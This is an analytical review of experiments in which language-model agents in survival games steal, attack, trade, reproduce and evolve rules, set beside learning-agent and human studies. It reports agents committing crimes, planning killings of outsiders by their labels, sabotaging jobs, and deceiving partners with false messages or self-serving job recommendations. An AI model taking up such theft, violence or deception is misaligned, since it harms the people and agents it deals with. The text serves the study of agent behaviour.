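The mixed world had two agents running on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Two of the Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The Grok agents committed crimes in 0.4 percent of their actions, about a tenth of the rate in the all-Grok world. One Claude agent, Kade, committed three crimes, although Claude agents committed none in the all-Claude world.

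Emergence AI calls such changes "normative drift" and suggests that a safe agent can learn bad behaviour from its neighbours. Kade's case looks more like retaliation. Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the library. Kade then threatened Flora once, stole from it twice, and committed no other crimes in 4,122 actions. This resembles Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliator strategy, which is peaceful until an opponent attacks it dangerously. The other Claude agent committed no crimes.

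The Grok agents may also have committed fewer crimes because they had only three of the ten roles. In the all-Grok world, Grok also played Anchor, a "conflict mediator" whose profile includes the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentions physical confrontations. The violence there began when another agent, Blackbox, punched Anchor and Anchor hit back. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used a newer Grok model for all ten roles, and in one set of 26 runs Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes (90 percent). They had added rewards for crime and adjusted their town until it was about as violent as the original Grok world, so their results are not independent evidence that Grok is aggressive. The results do show that violence can be spread very unevenly among agents that run on the same model.

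The role alone does not determine the behaviour either. In the mixed world, Gemini played Anchor and committed only three crimes. Kade is instructed to take risks that other agents avoid. When Claude played Kade in the mixed world, 0.07 percent of its actions were crimes, compared with 3.6 percent when Grok played Kade in the all-Grok world.

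## Does a harsher environment make language-model agents cooperate less?

In Gathering, scarcer apples led learning agents to shoot more. Language-model agents might respond to hardship the same way, but the lethal trials described above mostly compared models at a single level of hardship. Three projects from 2026 varied the hardship. In Survival Arena, agents needed more food each turn in some games than in others. In TerraLingua, food was scarce in some worlds and plentiful in another. In the Energy Society, agents used up energy by thinking.

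### Raising the upkeep in Survival Arena

Pasichnyk (2026) placed 16 agents on a nine-by-nine grid with eight sites for food and five for a second resource, tokens. All the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Each turn, an agent could gather, move, attack, offer a trade, rest, or train an attribute such as strength. The prompt listed these actions, the agent's own supplies and health, and any agents within two cells. It also described the setting as a "survival arena", which may suggest fighting.

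In the main series of games, Pasichnyk changed only the upkeep. An agent's starting supplies lasted more than 30 turns with an upkeep of 2, but only about 12 with an upkeep of 5. Games ran for up to 60 turns.

| Upkeep | Turns played | Survivors out of 16 | Attacks | Completed trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, first run | 60 | 3 | 76 | 11 |
| 2, second run | 60 | 4 | 85 | 12 |
| 4 | 60 | 2 | 63 | 12 |
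| 5 | 60 | 2 | 61 | 29 |
| 6 | 58 | 1 | 39 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 1 | 19 | 8 |

Pasichnyk infers that cooperation peaks at medium pressure, and compares this to the Yerkes-Dodson law, a 1908 idea from psychology that performance is best at a medium level of arousal. On this account, agents with low upkeep have little reason to trade, while those with high upkeep die before they can.

Even at the lowest upkeep in this series, at least 12 of the 16 agents died. All the worlds compared were therefore dangerous, to varying degrees, and the games did not test how agents behave when they can all expect to live.

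### Counting acts when agents die

Dead agents neither attack nor trade, so a game in which agents die early will contain fewer acts of every kind. Agents took 648 actions in the first game with an upkeep of 2 but only 201 in the game with an upkeep of 7. Dividing by the number of actions gives a different picture:

| Upkeep | Total actions | Attacks per 100 actions | Trade offers per 100 actions | Completed trades per 100 actions |
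|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, first run | 648 | 11.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 2, second run | About 740 | 11.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 537 | 11.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 419 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 308 | 12.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 201 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 |

Attacks fell by three quarters between the first and last rows of the table of raw counts, but attacks per action fell much less. If agents with an upkeep of 7 had attacked at the same rate as those in the first game, their 201 actions would have included about 24 attacks instead of 19. So about 52 of the 57 fewer attacks are explained by agents taking fewer actions, and only 5 by a lower attack rate, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

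The rate of completed trades more than doubled between the lowest and highest upkeep, even though the number of trades fell. The rate peaked at an upkeep of 5, as Pasichnyk's account predicts, but agents were also most likely to attack on any given turn at that upkeep.

Trade offers made up the largest share of agents' actions at the highest upkeep, but only 8 of about 19 offers there led to a trade, compared with 29 of about 35 at an upkeep of 5. Agents under extreme pressure therefore seem to have been willing to trade but less able to find a partner who would accept. The total number of actions fell as upkeep rose, which is a reason to use the share of offers when asking what living agents choose to do. Pasichnyk notes that this share rose but discounts the rise because the total was falling.

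A rate per action can also be misleading, because survivors have fewer neighbours to attack or trade with as other agents die. Counting only the turns on which another agent was within reach would be better. The games also differed in length. With an upkeep of 7, every action came from the first 20 turns, when many agents were still alive, while the longer games included many turns with few survivors. Comparing the first 20 turns of every game would be fairer.

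Deaths can also change a group's attack rate even when no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose five agents attack on 20 percent of their turns and five never attack, so the group's rate is 10 percent. If four of the peaceful agents die, the rate rises to 5 × 20 / 6, or about 17 percent. An observer might wrongly conclude that hunger had made the agents more violent.

### One game at most levels

Pasichnyk played only one game at each upkeep above 2, so the peak in trades depends on a single game. The two games with an upkeep of 2 had almost the same number of trades, which Pasichnyk takes as a sign that results vary little between runs. However, all games in the series used the same random seed, the number that determines chance events, so these two may have been more alike than independent games would be.

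In three earlier games with an upkeep of 2 and the same number of food and token sites, agents completed 37, 4 and 0 trades and made 58, 10 and 22 attacks. Trades varied more among these games than across all the levels of upkeep in the main series, where they ranged from 8 to 29. The earlier games may have differed from the main series in other rules, so they are not exact repeats. Several games at each level of upkeep, with different seeds, would be needed to show whether there is a curve at all.

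The earlier tests also included gentler conditions. With no upkeep, agents attacked 6 times in 60 turns and never traded. With an upkeep of 1, they attacked 16 times and traded three times, and with an upkeep of 2, they attacked 22 times and never traded. Seven or eight agents survived each of these games, so deaths probably do not explain the difference. Each number comes from one game, but the rise in attacks with upkeep resembles the pattern in Gathering.

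Pasichnyk also describes a "behavioral collapse" under extreme pressure. In early tests with an upkeep of 8 to 15, games lasted 5 to 10 turns and agents spent most of their actions moving. They probably moved so much because there were fewer food sites, not because the upkeep was higher. Pasichnyk had cut the food sites from eight to one or two, so most agents had to walk to reach any food. In the main series, which always had eight food sites, agents moved less as the upkeep rose, from 29.5 percent of actions at an upkeep of 2 to 23.4 percent at an upkeep of 7.

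### The game without attacks

In a final game, Pasichnyk let agents reproduce and saw no attacks. "Providers" could propose to have offspring, and "choosers" saw the provider's attributes and resources before deciding whether to accept. Each attempt used up 6 units of food and 3 tokens from the provider, and 12 units of food and 5 tokens from the chooser. Pasichnyk suggests that agents avoided attacking because it could harm potential mates or offspring, and presents reproduction as a softer form of pressure than the threat of death.

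| | Comparison game | Game with reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | 2 | 2 |
| Grid | 9 by 9 | 7 by 7 |
| Food sites | 8 | 8 |
| Length | 60 turns | 40 turns |
| Agents | 16 | 16, plus 3 offspring |
| Survivors | 3 | 12 |
| Attacks | 76 | 0 |
| Completed trades | 11 | 6 |
| Messages | Not possible | 8 |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the missing attacks. At least nine of the original agents lived through all 40 turns, and at the comparison game's attack rate they alone would have made about 40 attacks. But reproduction was only one of several changes. The smaller grid had the same number of food sites, so food was about 65 percent denser. Agents also had different roles and could send messages. Any of these changes might have reduced attacks. One of the earlier games with an upkeep of 2 had only 10 attacks, even without reproduction.

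The messages are not evidence for the effect of reproduction either, because agents in the comparison game could not send any. The new rules also kept the threat of death, since the upkeep was the same and 7 of the 19 agents died. To isolate the effect of reproduction, Pasichnyk would need to compare games that differ only in whether agents can reproduce.

Agents that can reproduce can still be violent. In the gridworld of Abrantes and colleagues, they spared their relatives but attacked others. On Masumori and Ikegami's grid, killing a neighbour could make room for an offspring.

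### Did plentiful food make agents more aggressive?

*TerraLingua* reports that agents were most aggressive when food was plentiful, which appears to go against the idea that hunger causes conflict. The paper suggests that agents who no longer had to struggle to survive turned to defending territory, and that moderate scarcity promotes cooperation by making it more valuable.

Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, each with 50 units of energy and a lifespan of at most 100 steps. Each step uses 1 unit, and producing an offspring uses 50. Agents have no attack action, but they can steal up to all the energy of any other agent in view, so a single theft can kill. All the agents run on the same model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

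The researchers ran five populations under each of eight conditions. The table shows the four conditions most relevant here. "Notes" are texts that agents can leave on the grid for others.

| Condition | Food | Past steps shown to agents | Agents can read notes | Average time before the population died out or the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Scarce | 1 | Yes | 1,671 steps |
| Long memory | Scarce | 20 | Yes | 755 steps |
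| Abundance | Plentiful | 20 | Yes | 419 steps |
| Inert notes | Scarce | 1 | No | 2,251 steps |

The abundance condition differs from the core condition in both food and memory, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of food. The long-memory condition is a better comparison because its agents have scarce food but the same memory as those in the abundance condition. Populations with plentiful food died out sooner than those in the long-memory condition, so extra food did not make these societies more stable. Every agent dies by its hundredth step, so a population must also reproduce often enough to survive, however well its members eat.

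Abundance produced the most aggression on only one of the two measures in *TerraLingua*. It had the highest aggression score for whole communities, at 0.33. For individual agents, abundance scored 0.093, or about one case of aggression for every 11 agents, while the condition with inert notes, where food was scarce, scored 0.12, or about one for every eight. The rates of stealing and giving also suggest that plenty of food did not make agents the most hostile. Agents in the inert-notes condition stole energy far more often than those in any other, while agents in the abundance and long-memory conditions gave energy away more often than the rest.

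These scores are based on labels rather than a tally of thefts or killings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the agents' records, labelled what it found, and then checked its own labels. It used "aggression" for sustained hostility, such as chasing or harassing others, and was instructed to merge similar events into one entry. An agent that stole 30 times could therefore score the same as one that stole a few times while making threats.

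How long agents live may also affect the scores. An agent that starves after 20 steps has less time to develop a sustained quarrel than one that lives for 100. If agents with plentiful food lived longer, they would have received more labels for aggression even if they were no more hostile per step. Agents with plentiful food also had more chances for conflict, because about 15 percent of all possible pairs interacted, compared with 5 percent when agents could not read notes.

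The choice of judge model can also change the result. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined agents that buy and sell goods. When an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter for its run, its odds of sending a misaligned message, such as a false statement, were 1.58 times as high as otherwise. With labels from two other judge models, the ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31, neither statistically significant. The study also did not establish whether agents lied to get more stock or made careless mistakes under pressure.

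Some of the aggression in TerraLingua had little to do with food. In most conditions, including abundance, each agent's prompt included random personality traits. In one example, an agent was assigned low agreeableness ("critical, aggressive") and high dominance. It had 59 units of energy and could see six pieces of food worth 10 units each. It had just stolen 10 units from a neighbour, and now tried to steal 20 more. The prompt also included fighting among the things agents were free to do.

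Shared notes may have affected cooperation more than the food supply did. The core and inert-notes conditions had the same food supply and memory, and differed only in whether agents could read what others had written. When they couldn't, they helped one another less and stole more. Agents can learn from notes where food is and who has promised to share it, which may make theft less attractive. But the more hostile populations without readable notes lasted longer on average.

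### When thinking uses up energy

Agents in *The Energy Society* face another kind of hardship, because every word they generate brings them closer to shutting down. Five agents based on small language models play for up to 30 rounds. In each round, they recommend actions to one another, then each attempts a job, donates energy or does nothing. The jobs are multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy. Agents that answer the same question correctly share its reward, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

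The energy an agent uses depends on how much text it generates and on the size of its model:

energy used = 0.015 × T × S^α

Here T is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model generates, S is the model's size in billions of parameters, and α is normally 0.5. A model with 4 billion parameters uses 30 units of energy to generate 1,000 tokens, and one with 9 billion uses 45. An agent with no energy left stops acting, but a donation can reactivate it.

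The researchers told agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total energy. They ran five games with each goal in every setting. The next table shows the sum of the agents' average active rounds, out of a possible 150 for the group. The share of donations is a rough calculation from the published averages.

| Setting | Active rounds, own goal | Active rounds, group goal | Donations, own goal | Donations, group goal |
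|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 12 jobs per round | 109 | 112 | None | About 11% of actions |
| 6 jobs per round | 106 | 108 | None | About 12% of actions |
| No discussion | 133 | 143 | Almost none | About 4% of actions |
| No penalty for model size | 150 | 150 | None | None |

Halving the number of jobs to six hardly affected donations or the group's total survival. However, each of the five agents could attempt only one job per round, so there were still enough jobs for everyone, although agents had less choice and were more likely to pick the same one. Using two or three jobs would have tested scarcity better.

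The agents' goal made a much larger difference. Under the baseline rules, agents with individual goals never donated, even though the two largest models ran out of energy in every game. With the group goal, the smaller models repeatedly reactivated the larger ones, and two of the donors sometimes ran out of energy themselves.

Despite this generosity, the group's total active time rose by only three rounds out of 150, as the larger models gained time and the smaller ones lost it. The largest model earned only 0.36 units of energy from jobs for each unit it used, so a gift of 500 units to it would typically bring back about 180. Donors who wanted to maximise the group's energy would often have done better to let it stay inactive.

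Talking also used energy. When the researchers removed the discussion, agents lasted longer with either goal, although they chose the same job far more often. The discussion helped agents avoid one another's jobs, but it apparently used more energy than this coordination saved. In most survival games, messages use little or no energy, so agents never have to choose between coordinating and saving energy.

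Without the penalty for model size, thinking used half as much energy per token for the smallest models and a third as much for the largest. No agent ran out of energy, and none donated under either goal. Nobody needed rescuing, so the lack of donations does not mean that the agents had become less cooperative. Agents may donate rarely because they refuse to help or because they have no reason to, just as attacks may be rare because most of the possible attackers are dead.

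The agents rarely tried to harm one another, but they had little to gain by it. In one setting, an agent could use 10 units of energy and its turn to make a job worthless. Unlike a robber, the saboteur gained none of the lost reward. Only one agent sabotaged jobs, four times in five games, when its goal was to maximise its own energy. Agents with individual goals used the discussion instead, more often recommending the same job to several others while choosing a different one for themselves, which would leave the others to share a single reward.

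### Need, goals and opportunities

These experiments fit the idea that need gives language-model agents more occasions both to help and to harm one another. They do not support a general rule that hardship makes agents less cooperative. In Survival Arena, agents with no upkeep never traded and seldom attacked, while trades and attacks both became more common in some of the harsher games. In the Energy Society, donations appeared only when agents ran out of energy.

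Whether need led agents to help one another depended on other conditions. In the Energy Society, agents faced the same costs whichever of two goals they were given, but under the baseline rules they rescued others only when the prompt told them to care about the group. In TerraLingua, when food was equally scarce, agents stole more if they could not read one another's notes. Each result comes from a different model and set of rules, with at most five runs per condition, so it is hard to say how large these effects would be elsewhere.

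A harsh environment can also make cooperation more valuable without making agents more willing to cooperate. Before testing language models, *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated groups of simple rule-based agents that shared a resource and started out altruistic, selfish or mixed. When the resource grew back slowly, altruistic groups sustained it longer, while selfish groups tended to overuse and exhaust it. When it grew back quickly, mixed groups did better. Because the researchers chose how altruistic the agents were at the start, these results do not show that hardship makes agents more restrained.

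Cooperation can help less when resources are very scarce, however. In Rehm's fishery, the power to make laws seemed to help groups when fish were abundant, but it gave them almost no advantage when the lake could not feed everyone.

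## Which dispositions survive over generations?

Under hardship, agents can learn to behave differently during their lives. Selection can also change the population over generations, even if no agent ever changes its behaviour, because some types leave more descendants than others. Geng and colleagues point out that similar equations can describe learning and selection, but that a mechanism that spreads cooperation through reproduction may not lead individual learners to cooperate.

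An aggressive agent can win every fight and still lose out to selection. Suppose half of a population is aggressive and always beats the peaceful half, but fighting uses up energy that would have fed offspring. Aggressive agents leave 1.5 surviving offspring each on average, and peaceful ones leave 2. In each generation,

new aggressive share = old aggressive share × (offspring per aggressive agent ÷ average offspring per agent).

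The share of aggressive agents falls from 50 to 43 percent after one generation and to 5 percent after ten. Over the same period, a learner rewarded for winning fights would have learned to fight more.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, combined learning with evolution. They drew groups of five from a population of 50 learners to play two games: Harvest, an overharvesting game like Commons Harvest, and Cleanup, in which apples grow only if some agents leave them to clean up waste. Agents could also penalise one another, with the same losses of reward as in Mohamed and colleagues' game. Agents learned from their own rewards plus an extra reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from how well all the players were doing. Evolution slowly altered these networks, so an agent could inherit one that raised or lowered its reward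 when others did well.

When each agent had its own network and met random partners, evolution produced mostly selfish motives. These agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without such a network, and only moderately better in Harvest. Cooperation did evolve when cooperative agents were matched with one another, and also among random partners when all five players shared one network that evolution selected by the group's total reward. A cooperative motive therefore spread only when its benefits went mainly to others that had it too. However, agents could not die in these games.

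### Four moral types among hunter-gatherers

Zhou and colleagues made survival and descendants the measure of success. Eight language-model agents, two of each moral type, start at age 10 with 20 health points. They lose health gradually and die of old age at 20, so only their descendants can reach the end of an 80-step run. The prompt assigns each agent one of these types:

- A **selfish** agent wants to live long and have many offspring, but will not help anyone, including its offspring.
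- A **kin-focused** agent cares for its relatives and may rob or kill anyone else for their benefit.
- A **reciprocal** agent helps agents that treat others well and are likely to return the help.
- A **universal** agent cares about everyone and never robs or fights, even in retaliation.

Offspring inherit their parent's type without mutation, so a type that dies out cannot return. In the reproduction game of *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, offspring instead inherit a mutated average of both parents' attributes. Inclusive-fitness rewards, such as those of Rosseau and colleagues, change what an agent learns to pursue rather than which agents remain in the population.

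The table gives the main rules, mostly as the agents' prompts describe them. Agents can also give one another health points.

| Action | Health points used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collect plants | None | Up to 3 plants, worth 3 points each |
| Hunt | 1, plus 4 after a miss | A hit takes 6 points from the prey; the agent that kills it gets all the food |
| Rob | 1 | If it succeeds, takes 3 points from the victim |
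| Fight | 1 | If it succeeds, takes 6 points from the victim; the attacker gains nothing |
| Reproduce | 10 | An offspring with 3 points |

Attacking other agents is a poor way to gain points under these rules. Agents are equally strong, so an attack succeeds 60 percent of the time. A robbery therefore brings an average of 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 points, compared with 9 for a full load of plants. Killing a rival with 20 points takes four successful blows, or about seven attempts. These use up about 7 of the attacker's points, most of what it needs to produce an offspring, while every survivor benefits from having one fewer competitor.

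### Which types survived?

Zhou and colleagues ran the baseline setting eight times and three other settings four times each, all with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In the baseline, food was plentiful, agents could see one another's types, and they had two rounds to talk and share before each round of hunting or gathering. The other settings each changed one of these conditions. The table shows the number of runs in which at least one agent of each type was alive at the end. Several types could survive in the same run.

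| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | All died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One round to talk and share | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Kin-focused agents did best in the baseline. They accepted help from universal agents and spent what they gained on their own families. Near the end of their lives, they gave their remaining health to their descendants, so little was wasted.

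The same devotion to kin could lead to the deaths of both parent and offspring when less help was available. In one run with a single round to talk and share, reproducing reduced a kin-focused parent's health from 15 to 5. The parent gave the newborn 2 more points and then starved, and the offspring died soon afterwards, although no one had attacked either of them.

When food was scarce, reciprocal agents survived in every run that had any survivors. Zhou and colleagues think this is because these agents shared with partners and excluded agents that took without giving. One selfish line also lasted to the end, alongside reciprocal agents.

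With so few runs, most differences between settings are uncertain. If scarcity had no effect on kin-focused agents, a gap as large as six of eight against none of four would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. If hiding types had no effect on universal agents, a gap as large as four of eight in the baseline against four of four with hidden types would occur by chance about 20 percent of the time. The counts also don't distinguish between a single survivor and a large family.

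### The cost of judging others

Zhou and colleagues argue that universal agents, which cooperate without first judging whom to trust, do well when that judgement is hard to make. Judging others takes time, which matters in a life of at most 20 steps, and a mistake can turn away a good partner. A universal agent's behaviour is also easy for others to interpret.

Suppose that working with a cooperative partner gains an agent 4 points, working with a cheat loses it 2, and three quarters of agents are cooperative. An agent that works with everyone gains an average of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 2.5 points per partner. An agent that judges each potential partner correctly with probability a, and works only with those it trusts, gains an average of 3.5a − 0.5 points per potential partner. Being selective is better only if a is above 86 percent, even if judging takes no time. If half of the agents are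 cheats, the threshold falls to 67 percent. Judging partners is therefore most useful when cheats are common and easy to recognise.

The results with hidden types fit this argument, since universal agents survived in all four runs and reciprocal agents in only two. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones. Selfish agents initially passed as cooperative and had offspring. Other agents eventually noticed that these families never shared and stopped inviting them to hunt, and the selfish lines died out about 30 steps later than when types were visible.

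When agents had only one round to talk, reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two, according to the table in Zhou and colleagues' paper. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless count this as another setting in which universal agents lead because judging others is difficult. Agents could still see one another's types, so the shortage of time affected negotiation more than judgement.

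### Did selfish agents eliminate themselves?

One run with scarce food shows what Zhou and colleagues mean by "self-purging":

1. At step 1, a reciprocal agent suggested that the others kill both selfish agents once they had built up their health.
2. At step 2, one selfish agent attacked the other, reducing its health from 20 to 14. It reasoned that an agent of its own type was the most dangerous competitor.
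3. The attacks continued until step 9. The victim never struck back. It tried to arrange hunts with the other agents, but they ignored it.
4. At step 10, a kin-focused agent killed the weakened victim.
5. At step 15, the reciprocal and kin-focused agents killed the remaining selfish agent.

Neither selfish agent left any offspring. Their conflict deprived them of a possible ally and made one of them easier to kill, but agents of other types killed both. The plan to kill them was made before either had harmed anyone, so it was a response to their visible labels rather than a punishment. In this run, cooperation between different types included killing outsiders.

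Zhou and colleagues say that the hostility between selfish agents emerged without instruction. The selfish prompt permits fighting to secure resources, though it does not tell agents to attack their own type. Every agent also reads that its "ultimate success metric" is how common its family is at the end. This makes every other family a competitor and gives an agent that cares about nobody else a reason to attack.

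### Did the design favour cooperators?

The experiment cannot show that language models develop morality through selection, because the prompts assign the dispositions. Zhou and colleagues accept that the agents are following instructions, and argue that the real result is which types survive, since no prompt determines that. The distinction is fair, but which types survive still depends on the game's rules.

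Hunting is one rule that may favour cooperators. According to the prompts, prey have about 13 health points, and it usually takes around four agents to kill one in a single round. Under the published formulas, a lone hunter hits about 75 percent of the time and needs three hits, so it uses about 8 points over four rounds to gain 13. A group can finish sooner and spread the risk if the agent that lands the last blow shares the food. However, the table of settings gives prey an average of only 5 health points, and a single hit would kill most of them, so it is unclear how much agents needed one another to hunt.

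The prompts also encourage reciprocity. Each agent fills in a detailed memory form, recording whether the hunter who killed the prey shared it fairly. The form includes an instruction to start planning retaliation if the hunter has not shared within three steps. These prompts may have made cheating less successful.

In Zhou and colleagues' robustness checks, another model, GPT-5, guessed each agent's type from its behaviour with 89 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 78 percent when agents had no memory, but stayed at 86 or 87 percent when the researchers reworded the prompts. These checks suggest that agents acted according to their assigned types, but they do not show whether the same types would survive under different rules.

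Zhou and colleagues repeated the baseline with two other models. Kin-focused agents survived in seven of eight runs with Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5, similar to the six of eight with GPT-5-mini. They also survived in two of four runs that began with 16 agents. The researchers report no such checks for the versions with scarce food, limited talk or hidden types. A version in which one agent could hunt as well as four would test whether cooperators still had an advantage.

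### Evolving the rules instead of the agents

Selection can also act on written rules that a whole group follows. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite such "constitutions" and kept the versions that scored well. Six agents in two teams gathered materials for building projects on a six-by-six grid. An attack killed its target with probability 0.25, and a theft took one item with probability 0.40. Every ten turns, the game killed the agent that had contributed least, so at most two could survive all 40 turns.

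The first constitution told agents to sabotage the other team, hoard materials and protect themselves. In ten runs with these rules, about a third of actions were aggressive and no agent survived. The best constitution found in 30 rounds of evolution had seven rules in order of priority. The first was to deposit useful materials at once, and the last was to avoid aggression unless attacked. Agents with these rules never attacked or stole, and two survived every run.

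The score subtracted points for conflict, and the model that rewrote the rules received the conflict rate, so this result does not show that selection produces peace on its own. Peace alone also does not explain the agents' success. Agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest were just as peaceful but completed only 30 percent of the projects, compared with 91 percent under the evolved rules. Messages and gifts made up 62 percent of their actions, compared with less than 1 percent for agents with the evolved rules.

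*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) then tested the peaceful rules against an enemy. Two factions of three agents, Blue and Red, had separate building projects on an eight-by-eight grid, and agents could not see who belonged to which faction. Attacks and thefts worked as before. The researchers switched off hunger and the regular killings, so agents fought over materials and scores rather than food. In each generation, a language model rewrote one or both constitutions, and test games determined which versions to keep.

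A faction's score was

S = 0.5 × share of projects completed + 0.3 × share of members alive − 0.2 × attacks on its own members.

At first, Kumar and colleagues selected Red's constitution by Red's own score. Red started with the aggressive constitution but came to focus on building. Killing one of Blue's three members lowered Blue's score by at least 0.1 but didn't directly raise Red's. To create conflict, Kumar and colleagues instead selected each evolving constitution by its own faction's score minus the opponent's. This made the mixed-motive game zero-sum, so peace that benefited both sides equally gave no selective advantage.

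### Did peaceful rules withstand aggressive ones?

The table shows Red's lead over Blue when evolution selected for relative scores. A negative number means that Blue was ahead.

| Blue's rules | Conditions | Red's average lead | Red's lead in generation 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, fixed | Usual attacks | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Peaceful, fixed | Attacks rarely succeed without an ally near the target | −0.66 | −0.40 |
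| Evolving from peaceful | Usual attacks | About 0 | +0.19 |
| Evolving from peaceful | Red sees all agents' actions, Blue only its own members' | Not reported | +0.42 |

When Blue kept the peaceful rules, Red never took the lead in 30 generations. One reason may be that an attack fails three times in four, so the victim can usually respond. The peaceful rules let the victim strike back, much like Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliator. Red fell even further behind when lone attacks succeeded only 5 percent of the time and attacks with a nearby ally succeeded 60 percent of the time. Its agents rarely managed to coordinate an attack.

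Blue did worse when its rules could change. It scored between 0.54 and 0.73 with fixed peaceful rules in the generations that Kumar and colleagues list, and between −0.22 and 0.34 when both constitutions evolved. Selecting for relative success can reward a change that hurts both factions if it hurts the opponent more. The search may also have kept bad rules that did well by chance, because each constitution played only two test games per evaluation.

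The peaceful rules could not withstand agents devoted entirely to killing. Kumar and colleagues wrote a 20-line program that walked to the nearest enemy and attacked, and it killed all of Blue by turn 8. Three attackers within reach of their targets average 0.75 kills per turn, which leaves little time for retaliation to work. Red's evolved rules had been less dangerous partly because its agents also had to build.

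Evolution came closer to this program when the researchers selected Red only for lowering Blue's score. With five test games per evaluation, Red kept Blue's score between about 0.13 and 0.40 throughout. With two games per evaluation, Red became less effective over time, and rules about productive work returned even though they earned Red nothing. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to noisy evaluations combined with the rewriting model's tendencies. Each of these results comes from a single evolutionary run.

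The rewriting model's tendencies could also make peaceful rules appear more successful than they are. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) show how to check for this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They evolved the prompts of agents that solved arithmetic problems, replacing bankrupt agents with rewritten copies of successful ones. In a control, they replaced agents at random. Over ten runs, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent when wrong answers led to fines. It also rose from 38 to 67 percent in the control, although that change was not statistically significant. A similar control for the constitutions would rewrite the aggressive rules for 30 generations without selection, to see whether they became more peaceful anyway.

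## Do people fight less in the same kind of game?

How artificial agents behave in these games depends on the rules and on what shaped the agents beforehand, such as a language model's earlier training. Letting people play is one way to separate the two. Researchers have paid volunteers to forage, steal and fight in simulated worlds much like the ones above. The rules differ too much to compare attack rates directly, but people do attack and steal in these games, and many start out doing so. They also often settle on rules about who owns what, particularly when they can talk.

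### Respect for whoever arrives first

In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property* (DeScioli and Wilson, 2011), groups of ten people moved avatars around a virtual world and collected food items that they could exchange for cash. When two players wanted the same item, each could injure the other's avatar, smile at it or leave. Wilson (2015) notes in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* that the players could not discuss the situation.

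DeScioli and Wilson spread the food evenly in one version of their game and clustered it in patches in the other. With patches, the avatar that arrived first was more likely to win a dispute, which they interpret as a convention of ownership. With evenly spread food, damaging fights were rare and no such convention appeared. This makes sense if players can walk to the next item when food is spread evenly, so they don't need a rule about who gives way.

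Such a convention raises the average payoff in the Hawk-Dove game. In the earlier example, with 12 units of food and a loss of 20 from a lost fight, agents without a convention average 2.4 units. If the first to arrive always plays Hawk and the latecomer always plays Dove, an agent that arrives first half the time averages 6 units, as much as if everyone played Dove. Neither agent gains by breaking the convention. A latecomer that fights averages (12 − 20)/2 = −4 instead of 0, and a first arrival that shares gets 6 instead of 12.

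The opposite convention, in which the latecomer always wins, would be just as stable by this calculation, but people seem to favor the possessor. When Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti gave one player possession in a laboratory Hawk-Dove game, the only convention that emerged was that the possessor wins.

Possession seems to matter more than effort. Wilson describes an experiment modelled on whaling, in which up to six players threw lines at drifting circles worth 60 or 100 cents each. If two players caught the same 100-cent circle, each got 25 cents and the rest was lost. When the circles were slow, groups readily agreed that a circle belonged to the player whose line was holding it. When the circles were fast and hard to catch, a player could mark one with a more expensive coloured line. The players did not reliably treat the mark as a claim after the circle escaped, although American whalers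 had such a rule for sperm whales. Wilson explains this with Adam Smith's idea that losing something you hold hurts more than failing to get something you expected.

Learning agents can hold territory without a convention that latecomers give way to whoever arrived first, even if they might win a fight. In Perolat and colleagues' commons, agents held territory by shooting intruders. Reddi and Vinnicombe's agents came closer to the convention in that one of them always gave way, though not because the other had arrived first.

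### Food worth defending

People's attacks on outsiders also depend on what there is to defend. In *Consistent differences in a virtual world model of ape societies*, Wilson, Brosnan and colleagues (2020) asked whether diet could explain why chimpanzees are more hostile to strangers than bonobos are. Ninety-six people played in eight groups of 12, for 35 "days" of 90 seconds each. Players earned about $16 on average, with a range of about $3 to $28.

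Players could eat fruit, which was valuable but limited, or grass, which was worth little but never ran out. Four groups had 120 pieces of fruit a day. The other four had 40, but could eat grass three times as fast, so the total amount of food was the same. Each world also had three outsiders labelled "pirates", which appeared one at a time and ate fruit but never grass. A player who attacked one without help suffered a large loss and achieved nothing. Two attackers drove it away for the day, and three killed it.

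The groups with more fruit attacked pirates 146 times, and the groups that lived mainly on grass attacked them 56 times. All four fruit groups attacked more than any grass group, which would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The counts probably understate the difference, because two of the fruit groups killed all three pirates and had nobody left to attack. The grass groups' attacks also fell from 43 in the first half of the game to 13 in the second.

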